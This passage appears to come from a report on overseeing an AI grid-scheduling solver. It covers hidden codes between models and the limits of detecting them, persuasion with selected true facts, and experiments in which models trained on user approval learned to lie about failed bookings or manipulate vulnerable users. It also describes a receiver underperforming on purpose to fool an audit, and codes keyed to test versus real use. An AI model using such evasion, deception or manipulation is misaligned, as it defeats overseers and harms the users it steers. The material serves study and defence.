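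A positive gap can occur without a hidden message if the sentinel is worse at reading the text. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend trying several sentinels of different abilities. A gap that persists with capable sentinels is better evidence of a code.

The normalised gap also depends heavily on how much of the code the sentinel knows. In an experiment on tracking coin flips, the researchers trained one model to reason with four codewords. The gap was 0.92 against a sentinel that knew none of them and 0.29 against one that had learned two. In tests on a model with two codewords, giving the sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because the sentinel worked out the code more often.

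### The loan-summary experiment

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on summaries of fictional loan applications. The correct decision depended entirely on nationality, with every English applicant accepted and every Welsh applicant rejected. An applicant's finances predicted the decision only about 70% of the time, so a reader who could not learn the applicant's nationality was unlikely to do better.

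The researchers devised six codes for nationality. Two used formatting, two used word choice or grammar, and two used the meaning of the summary, such as how it interpreted a fact. For each code, they fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write coded summaries and, separately, to decide applications from them. This model was the receiver. They trained the sentinel on 1,500 uncoded summaries, and it reached 68.2% accuracy on new uncoded ones.

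They then gave both readers 1,000 coded summaries per code. The receiver made the right decision every time and beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points. They also had a language model paraphrase the summaries, once lightly and once aggressively, to see whether the receiver could still use the code.

| Where the code was | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap (points) | Receiver after light paraphrase | Receiver after aggressive paraphrase |
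|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, code 1 | 48% | 52 | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, code 2 | 66% | 34 | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, code 1 | 73% | 28 | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, code 2 | 74% | 27 | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, code 1 | 52% | 48 | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, code 2 | 72% | 28 | 100% | 100% |

A perfect receiver should beat a sentinel limited to 70% by about 30 points, and four of the six gaps are close to that. The largest gap, 52 points, is partly an artefact. The coded summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones the sentinel had trained on, so it accepted applicants regardless of their finances. When the researchers asked the sentinel to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

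Rewriting did not help with the 48-point gap. In that code, summaries of Welsh applications included invented risk categories that misled the sentinel but that the receiver ignored. Anwar and colleagues therefore think most of the gap is genuine.

The experiment shows that the measure can detect planted codes when researchers already know the right audit question. It doesn't show that language models invent such codes, or that an auditor would catch one without knowing what to ask. Codes that arise by accident in training may also be messier than planted ones.

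The paraphrasing results are discouraging for a company that hopes to remove hidden messages from its outputs. Light paraphrasing fully removed only one of the six codes. Aggressive paraphrasing disrupted the formatting and wording codes. Neither had much effect on the codes based on meaning, since a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning. Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, in one case turning annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, an error by a factor of 12. A company that paraphrased a verified schedule this way would have to verify it again.

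Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to write positive summaries for one nationality and negative summaries for the other. The trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The tone carried the information openly. By this definition, a persuasive tone is not steganography, however much it influences a reader.

That result is hard to reconcile with the last code in the table, which also relied on favourable or unfavourable interpretations of the same facts but produced a gap of 28 points. The difference may be due to the sentinels. The one in the table was trained on ordinary summaries, where finances were the best guide, and may have given little weight to tone. An auditor who trains a sentinel too narrowly could therefore mistake an open signal for a secret one.

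### What the gap can miss

The method works only if the auditor has the receiver, or a copy of it, and can test it safely. The grid company could do this with a later version of its own solver, but not with an unknown program outside the company. A receiver that understands the test could also perform badly on purpose. The test also misses messages that don't affect the receiver's answers while it is running, such as an instruction to wait six months.

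Even a perfectly run test can miss a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of audit tasks, some message produces a gap of zero on every listed task and a positive gap on some task outside the list. For example, a grid company might check whether schedules leak customer data or passwords and miss a message about when to disable an alarm.

They also prove that a message can stay invisible if the auditor leaves out a relevant fact about the receiver's situation. For example, a message might mean either "believe tomorrow's storm warning" or "assume the opposite". A receiver that hasn't seen the warning learns nothing useful about the storm from the message, so the gap is zero. Once it has the warning, it can use the same message to work out whether a storm is coming. The missing fact could also be whether the receiver is in a test or in real use, which is difficult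 for an auditor to disguise completely.

A proof checker of a few hundred lines cannot act as a trusted sentinel for a capable AI system. The company would need a second AI system that reads about as well as the receiver and that it has good reason to trust. If it had one, it might prefer to let that system write the schedules.

The 2025 studies that Anwar and colleagues review found that language models could use simple codes when instructed or trained to, but did worse on longer or more complex tasks. Anwar and colleagues called these abilities "nascent" in April 2026, though newer models may be more capable.

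## Persuasive framing and the selection of true facts

The slanted loan summaries showed that a search for hidden codes won't catch framing. A grid company might try to control framing by having a trusted program check that every statement in the solver's explanation is true. This would catch lies, but a sender can steer even a careful, perfectly rational reader without lying.

### The prosecutor and the judge

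*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get convictions.

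If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below her threshold. If he uncovers the whole truth every time, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that has two possible results, g (the evidence points to guilt) and i (it points to innocence), with these probabilities:

Pr(g | guilty) = 1 and Pr(i | guilty) = 0

Pr(g | innocent) = 3/7 and Pr(i | innocent) = 4/7

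Out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones all produce result g. So do 30 of the 70 innocent ones, while the other 40 produce result i. When the judge hears g, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

Pr(guilty | g) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That just meets her threshold, so she convicts. She ends up convicting 60 defendants out of 100 while knowing that 70 are innocent.

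The judge reasons correctly. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs after the investigation average out to her starting belief, and they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor controls how those beliefs spread around the average. He gains nothing by making her more than 50% sure of guilt and loses nothing when she becomes certain of innocence, since she would have acquitted that defendant anyway. If she convicts at probability t and starts from a lower probability p, he can secure convictions in at most p/t of cases, so a judge who insisted on 90% certainty would convict only a third of defendants.

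The investigation also doesn't make the judge more accurate, even though its evidence is true and relevant and changes 60 of her 100 verdicts. She would get 70 right by acquitting everyone. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain in this way if he has information he would want to share and a slight change in the receiver's beliefs would not change her decision. The second condition almost always holds when the receiver has only a few options, such as approving or rejecting a schedule.

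### Choosing which true facts to report

Suppose 30% of the schedules that pass the grid company's checks are sound, meaning that an operator who knew everything about them would still approve them. The rest have some drawback that the specification doesn't cover. The operator approves a schedule if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound, and the solver's objective rewards approval. The solver can run one simulation and describe the result in its explanation. Suppose it picks a simulation that all the sound schedules and three in seven of the flawed ones survive, and always reports the result truthfully. The operator will then approve 60% of schedules, and half of those will be flawed. A verifier could rerun the simulation and confirm that the reported result is true.

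The prosecutor in the original example can't hide a result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same if he could, as long as the judge knows which investigation he carried out and can verify whatever he tells her. If he withholds a result, she can assume the worst.

An operator usually doesn't know which simulations the solver ran, so she can't draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Suppose the solver simulates ten different storms. A sound schedule survives each storm with probability 0.8 and a flawed one with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The explanation truthfully describes three storms that the schedule survived. If the operator takes these for a random sample, Bayes' rule raises her belief that the schedule is sound from 30% to 77%. But 83% of flawed schedules survive at least three of the ten storms, so the solver can nearly always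 find three good results. If 77% is enough for her to approve a schedule, she will approve about 88% of them. If she knew that the solver had picked the best three results of ten, her belief would rise only to 34%, and she would approve none.

The 60% figure is therefore a ceiling on what a sender can achieve with a reader who understands how the sender selects evidence. Real readers may not reason this way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after advice from an opaque algorithm, suggests that they may not treat the advice as evidence of known strength. It describes them as inclined to stay near their first opinion, to weigh advice by their confidence, and to react differently depending on whether it confirms what they already thought. These tendencies make it harder to steer people precisely, but don't necessarily make people less open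 to influence.

A sender also needs to know something about the reader. If the solver designs its simulation for an operator who approves at 50% but she requires 60%, she will reject every schedule. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. A solver with access to past approvals would be in a similar position.

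### Lies, omissions and other ways to slant an explanation

Philosophers and psychologists often distinguish manipulation from persuasion that appeals to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. A verifier can't apply that definition directly, because it depends on what happens in the reader's mind. The verifier can only test the text and how the company's software presents it.

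| Technique | Example in the maintenance schedule | What a verifier could test |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The explanation claims that every substation keeps a backup supply, when one does not | Whether the claim is true, once somebody has translated it into a formal statement |
| Omission | It leaves out that both operators who can restart the network are away on the same night | Whether it includes every item on a fixed list |
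| Emphasis | It spends two paragraphs on savings and half a sentence on a thin safety margin | Length and layout, but hardly the force of a word like "only" |
| Ordering | It mentions a postponed inspection last, after 19 routine jobs | Whether the facts follow a set order, such as by date |
| Choice of default | The schedule takes effect at six o'clock unless somebody objects | Whether the default is the one the company chose |

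Lies are the easiest of these to test for, but only in statements with a precise meaning. A program can compare "the repair is three weeks overdue" with the maintenance records. To check "the southern line is in good condition", somebody has to decide what counts as good.

Omission is much harder to test because a short explanation has to leave out nearly everything. If each of the 20 jobs has ten relevant facts and the explanation has room for five facts in total, the solver can choose among about 2.5 billion sets of true facts, which adds about 31 bits to its choice of schedule. Requiring the explanation to include "everything relevant" would be useless without a formal definition of relevance, and writing that definition is as hard as listing all of a schedule's important consequences.

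Every explanation has some order and every approval system has some default, so the company can't eliminate either. But it can choose both itself and check that the software follows those choices. The default deserves attention because people often leave defaults unchanged. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) mention this kind of inertia as a known feature of retirement saving in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*.

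### How far facts alone can move people

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI systems concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best of the strategies the researchers gave the models, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

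False claims did not seem to cause the effect. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. However, the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a check that removed every false statement would leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

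The same study tested steering by selection. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing among 12 candidates takes about 3.6 bits of information. Selection added an average of 2.3 points for two open models, and raised the smaller one from about 6 points to about 9. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, whose candidate replies may have resembled each other more.

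Language models can now persuade better than professionals, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI systems raised it by about 21 pence.

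The AI systems lost their advantage when the researchers limited them to messages of about 50 words, sent after delays of about a minute and a half. Under these limits, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that each extra claim changes minds. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

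### Decisions made with a slanted assistant

An operator approving a schedule is making a decision, which may differ from rating an opinion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI assistant about hypothetical choices with one good option and three harmful ones. One group had an assistant meant to help them, a second had one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had one with the same kind of goal plus a set of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the hidden goal alone, 60% with the added tactics, and 28% with the helpful assistant (the abstract gives 36%). In scenarios about emotional problems, the rate was about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one.

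Most people did not seem to notice. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The tactics made people more suspicious but did not make the assistant more effective overall. Because these assistants were free to lie, the experiment can't show how much they would have achieved using only true statements.

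Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, come closer to testing that. They gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, on half of these participants, and told it not to deceive the other half or make anything up.

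In the investment task, people divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. The model with instructions not to deceive changed more people's preferences than the cards did, and got more of them to stake bonus money on their decision. On both measures, its results did not differ significantly from those of the model with manipulative instructions. But in the supplement task, the model with instructions not to deceive was no better than the cards at reversing a preference and worse at strengthening one. In the policy task, an automated judge still found manipulative cues in 9% of that model's replies, compared with 30% for the model with manipulative instructions.

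Advice can be slanted even when nobody meant to steer the reader. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment at a Chinese hospital, where researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot routinely warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. The paper links this pattern to safeguards developers add to avoid liability. Access to the chatbot changed which care patients received and made them less likely to follow their doctor's advice.

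### One recommendation about one task

An experiment by Choi and colleagues is much closer to the operator's situation. They recruited 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions and asked them to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw one fixed recommendation from an AI system and could revise the allocation. Half saw an aggressive portfolio and half saw a conservative one. Participants could earn a bonus that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

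The two recommendations had nearly equal Sharpe ratios. This common measure divides a portfolio's return above that of a nearly riskless product by its volatility. The aggressive portfolio's expected annual return was 3.1 percentage points higher and its volatility was 6.3 points higher, but the ratios differed by only 0.07. Which portfolio had the better ratio depended on how closely the researchers assumed the products' returns moved together.

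To measure influence, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. After adjustment for starting portfolios, people who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.37 further along the line than those who saw the conservative one, or 37% of the distance between the two recommendations. Of all participants, 81% revised their allocation, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen, by about half the distance on average. The choice of recommendation changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratios.

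Both recommendations came from ordinary language models with the same product information, and nobody wrote them to manipulate the participants. The researchers gave each model the same request 100 times and used the portfolio it returned most often, which came up 32 times for one model and 16 times for the other. An investor who asked once could easily have received a different portfolio, and would probably have moved part of the way towards that one instead.

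### Telling people what to do or telling them what was found

A recommendation can have a very different effect from a description that carries the same information. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw a language model's output, either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence. For some participants, the model was biased and chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

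Without AI advice, neither group showed any detectable bias. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslims as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With biased flags, Adam and colleagues found no significant difference. They also estimated how much a model output in favour of calling the police raised the odds that a participant would do so. An odds ratio of 1 means the output had no effect.

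| Participants | Biased recommendation | Biased flag | Unbiased recommendation | Unbiased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

The model raised a flag in exactly those cases where it would have recommended calling the police, so both versions carried the same single bit of information. Their effects differed only because of the wording, which counts against any claim that advice becomes safe once it carries few enough bits. Flags protected people from the biased model, but they also weakened the influence of the unbiased one. A company that replaces recommendations with flags should expect its operators to ignore some good advice as well as bad.

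Professional experience did little to protect people against biased recommendations. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) cites a similar finding from another area of medicine, in which clinicians prescribed antidepressants less accurately with incorrect AI recommendations than with no advice.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that a description can favour goals and values the decision-maker doesn't share, even if it leaves the decision to them. For example, someone had to decide that a model should flag the risk of violence and not the risk of harm from the police.

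### From conversations to control rooms

The effects measured in political conversations are probably larger than a solver could achieve with one written explanation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single 200-word messages from the same models. The gap was about 3 to 3.6 points, so the single messages must have shifted opinions by about 7 points. A schedule's explanation is about 200 words long, and the operator can't ask follow-up questions. She also knows more about power grids than most people know about the policies in those experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI systems had a smaller advantage over human persuaders when listeners were well informed.

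Much of the persuasive effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, an average shift of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. This is much less reassuring for approvals than for political beliefs, since the explanation only has to persuade the operator until they sign. Each monthly schedule would also come with a new explanation, and single-session experiments can't measure whether the effects build up.

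Other features of the job could make an operator easier to influence than the participants in these experiments. The pension savers had already chosen a portfolio and gave that choice a lot of weight. An operator who sees the solver's schedule before forming a view has no earlier choice to weigh against it. She also often has to accept or reject the schedule as a whole, while the savers could move halfway toward the recommendation. Like the judge, she may switch from one decision to the other after a small change in belief. The savers also weren't told that a verifier had approved the recommendation, as an operator would be.

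Most of the persuasion experiments used models explicitly instructed to persuade. They show how people respond when a system tries to influence them, but not whether a scheduling program would ever try to.

### Removing the explanation

The simplest remedy is to delete the solver's free text and show operators only the schedule. Choi and colleagues tested something similar by showing a short rationale with the recommendation to only half of their participants. Pass-through was 41% with the rationale and 32% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 22 points. The rationales were ordinary explanations that nobody had selected for their persuasive effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about slanted explanations, but it does show that a recommendation can influence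 people substantially without any explanation.

Deleting the text can remove information that the operator needs to catch a mistake. Suppose she reads in the explanation that the crew will use the spare transformer at the southern depot, and she knows that a neighbouring company borrowed it last week. She can stop the job, but she would not have found the false assumption from the start times alone. However, explanations don't reliably help people find mistakes. Adam and colleagues cite research in which making a model easier to interpret did not solve the problem and sometimes made people worse at detecting its errors.

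A limit on length is less drastic. The 2026 persuasion experiments suggest that short, slow messages reduce an AI system's advantage, though even then the systems shifted opinions by roughly 10 points. A shorter text also has to omit more, and the solver decides what to omit if it still writes the text.

### Writing the explanation with a trusted template

The company could instead have a small trusted program generate the explanation from the verified schedule. For each job, the program would fill in fixed sentences with the start time, the deadline, the equipment out of service and the remaining safety margin. It would list the jobs by date and use the same layout every month. It could also print the assumptions in the input data, including where the spare transformers are supposed to be, so that the operator could still notice that one is missing.

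This stops the solver from controlling wording, emphasis, ordering and omission, and the company can test the program like any other small piece of software. But the solver still chooses the schedule, which determines the facts that go into the template. If the template reports only the lowest safety margin of the first week, a solver that benefits from approval can move the riskiest jobs to the second week. The operator would then read an accurate, reassuring page that doesn't show the risk from those jobs.

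The prosecutor gains his advantage by choosing the investigation. To limit the solver's influence, the company can make that choice itself by fixing a set of simulations in advance, running all of them on every schedule and printing every result. In the example with ten storms, the operator would see all ten results and could no longer mistake the best three for a random sample. A solver with access to the ten storms could still design schedules that do well in those and badly in an eleventh. The company can respond by drawing new storms at random after the schedule is final, though this takes more computing time and makes the report longer.

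A template can't explain why the solver preferred one schedule to another, because the schedule doesn't contain the reason. The trusted program can partly make up for this by changing one thing and checking whether the schedule still passes at the same cost, as in the test for kidney matchings. This shows the operator where the solver had a free choice, but only for the changes somebody thought to test. After a year of identically formatted pages, she may also skip over an important line.

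### Showing several schedules

A list of several passing schedules helps the operator notice missing requirements and weakens the suggestion that there is only one correct answer. But a solver that selects the list can make its preferred schedule look good by including worse alternatives. It could offer one schedule that keeps the crew away from home for nine nights, another that leaves the control room short-staffed for a week, and a third with neither problem. The operator will probably pick the third, and may never learn that thousands of other schedules also avoid both problems.

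Seeing the alternatives doesn't protect people from a biased adviser either. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, participants could see all four options, including the good one, but those with a manipulative assistant still switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases. The company would do better to combine several schedules with the trusted template and not let any solver comment on them.

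It could also get the alternatives from a second solver that another team built, which would make it harder for either solver to control the comparison. The company would pay for two solvers, and the operator would have several 20-job schedules to read each month instead of one. If she is short of time, she may approve whichever comes first, so the trusted program should put them in random order.

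## Whether a narrow solver has reason or knowledge to steer people

Nobody instructs a scheduling program to persuade anyone. It reads a list of jobs, returns a schedule and stops, and its data about people may go no further than how many hours they can work. This suggests an argument that such a program is harmless, which rests on three premises about what steering requires:

1. An optimizer steers people systematically only if their reactions can improve its score.
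2. It also needs a model of those people, meaning some way to predict how they will react to different outputs.
3. It needs a channel, meaning an output that reaches them and that it has some freedom to vary.

If the company scores the solver on the plan alone, the solver can't improve its score by influencing how people react. If the developers train it only on narrow data, it has no model of the operators. Lacking either a reason or that knowledge would be enough to prevent steering, even though the order of the maintenance jobs alone can carry 51 bits of information to the crew. A solver that works once and keeps no memory also can't test a phrase on the crew and reuse it in a later plan.

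The argument covers only systematic steering. A solver with no incentive to steer people and no knowledge of them can still send both experienced operators away on the same night by accident. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the solver has wishes or plans of its own. An incentive exists whenever a change in people's reactions would raise the solver's score, and that depends on how the company calculates the score.

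### Scoring by formula

Suppose the company calculates the cost of a schedule by adding up wages, parts and backup generator hire, all determined by the start times. If x is the output, the score is a function J(x) that doesn't include the reader. The same schedule gets the same score whether its explanation is reassuring or alarming, so a search for the lowest cost doesn't favor either explanation. More computing power doesn't change this. The argument works well for the many conventional scheduling programs that fit this description.

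The company could still unintentionally select for people's reactions. Suppose it tries five versions of the solver, all scored by the same formula, and keeps the one whose schedules draw the fewest complaints. Choosing one of five provides about 2.3 bits of selection, which favours whatever makes operators complain less, including explanations that leave out bad news. Similar selection occurs if operators can reject a schedule and the company reruns the solver until they accept one. The selection is weak in both cases, but it can build up over years of updates.

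### Scoring by simulated results

A formula can be a poor guide to what a schedule will cost, because crews don't always follow schedules. A careful company might therefore simulate the whole month, including whether staff comply. The score becomes an average over the staff's possible reactions r:

J(x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) V(x, r)

Here V(x, r) is the result if the company issues output x and the staff have reaction r. The output now affects the score in two ways, through the work itself and through the probability of each reaction.

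In a made-up example, a schedule costs £100,000 if the crew follows it and £130,000 if they don't. If the explanation mentions a thin safety margin in the first week, the crew follows the schedule 70% of the time, and the expected cost is £109,000. Without that warning, they follow it 95% of the time, and the expected cost is £101,500. A different schedule that the crew likes better costs £104,000 if they follow it, which they do 90% of the time, so its expected cost is £106,600. Writing a schedule that people are happier to follow is good management, but leaving out the warning saves more money. The solver will leave it out if the solver writes the explanation and the simulation predicts the effect of the wording.

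Operations researchers have good reasons to include compliance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by about 6%. They model a person who follows the algorithm's policy with weight θ and otherwise falls back on old habits:

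π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet then search for the recommendation π_alg that gives the best results after this mixing. It can differ from the best policy for people who always obey. For example, a plan might be cheapest if the crew completes every step but dangerous if they return to their usual routine halfway through. They prove that even rare departures from a recommendation can make the results arbitrarily bad.

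In their basic model θ is a fixed number, so the algorithm adapts to people's disobedience but can't reduce it. They also discuss versions in which compliance depends on the recommended action, so the algorithm can do better by recommending something because people will accept it. A harmless example comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where workers had more than a 50% chance of overruling the algorithm. Non-compliance fell by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.

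A planner's best plan can also include changing how much people trust it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm and a person cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The person could let the robot pick up each object or step in and do it instead. The team scored as follows.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
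|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used data from 222 people to model how trust changes after each success or failure and how it affects a person's decision to step in. They then computed the strategy with the highest expected team score. The score included no reward for trust, but the robot moved the three bottles first and left the glass until it estimated that the person trusted it enough. A robot that ignored trust went straight for the glass, and nervous participants stopped it. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, the strategy that built trust first led to fewer interventions.

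When Chen and colleagues made the robot likely to fail, its best strategy sometimes included dropping a bottle on purpose. If the robot breaks the glass with probability p, letting it try is worth 3(1 − p) − 9p = 3 − 12p points. Having the person take over is worth zero, which is better once p exceeds 25%. At p = 75%, letting the robot try is worth −6. Dropping a bottle loses the team one point, so at that failure rate it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the person takes over the glass by more than about 17 percentage points.

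This robot shared the person's goal, and lowering misplaced trust was good for both of them. But it lowered that trust by giving a false impression of how well it handles bottles, and the model was built on the assumption that people would not expect the robot to deceive them. Nobody programmed either tactic, and neither requires a wish for power. A grid solver with a similar model of the crew could schedule easy jobs first so that nobody questions the hard ones.

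Formal specifications don't rule out a solver having reason or knowledge to steer people. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines requirements written in formal logic with a model of how a supervisor's trust affects when they take over from the robot. The planner can take that trust into account when choosing among plans that meet the requirements.

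### Scoring by approval

The company could also train a solver on operators' decisions, rewarding it for each schedule they approve. Operators notice problems that the formula misses, but this training would also reward anything else that leads them to approve a schedule. If operators approve 60% of schedules with a short, cheerful explanation and 50% of equally good schedules with a full list of risks, training will favour the cheerful explanation.

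A solver trained on operators' approvals and rejections gets both an incentive to steer operators and some knowledge of them, since each decision also provides data about what they accept. It does not need an explicit theory of the operators, because training only has to make approved kinds of output more common. Limiting the finished solver to one schedule does not help much, because it has already been through thousands in training.

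### Manipulation learned from user feedback

The best early demonstration comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model claimed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave better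 ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this second set-up was unrealistic.

Two of the four tasks had only a single exchange, so the model did not need a long relationship with people to learn to manipulate them. In one of these, users described a personal problem as they might to a therapist. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and treated nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change.

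Williams and colleagues' attempts to prevent this are especially relevant to a company that plans to check explanations for truth. They had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

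Since these users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can produce when people reward manipulation, but gives little evidence of how often real people do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a deployed case, an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it, partly because users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

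In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and training reinforced the one that most of the 20 simulated readers preferred. Harmful content increased in 9 of 10 comparisons between the models before and after training, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The most extreme result came from the Qwen model on social media, where readers preferred the trained version to the original in 57.5% of match-ups and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Pressure to please an audience usually made the models less truthful in these experiments, but not always. For the Llama model on the same task, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as engagement rose.

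Real users also seem to like some conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with the AI assistant Claude, looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often because they regretted it. But ratings were above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, which makes approval a poor check on errors that users haven't noticed.

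These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers use during training to score a language model's answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When it picked the best of up to 32 candidate answers to prompts designed to invite this kind of harm, the rate of harmful answers changed little. Training on approval may therefore do less damage when approval is only one part of the score.

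Developers who train on user reactions know about the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a program that predicts how often users will react to a message with "love". Its predictions closely matched real reactions across ten past updates, but the paper warns that relying on it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several specific user behaviours instead of one reaction, so that developers can see which ones a model is exploiting. A grid company could similarly record why operators approved a schedule, but it would still be rewarding the solver for their reactions.

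### Keeping the solver ignorant

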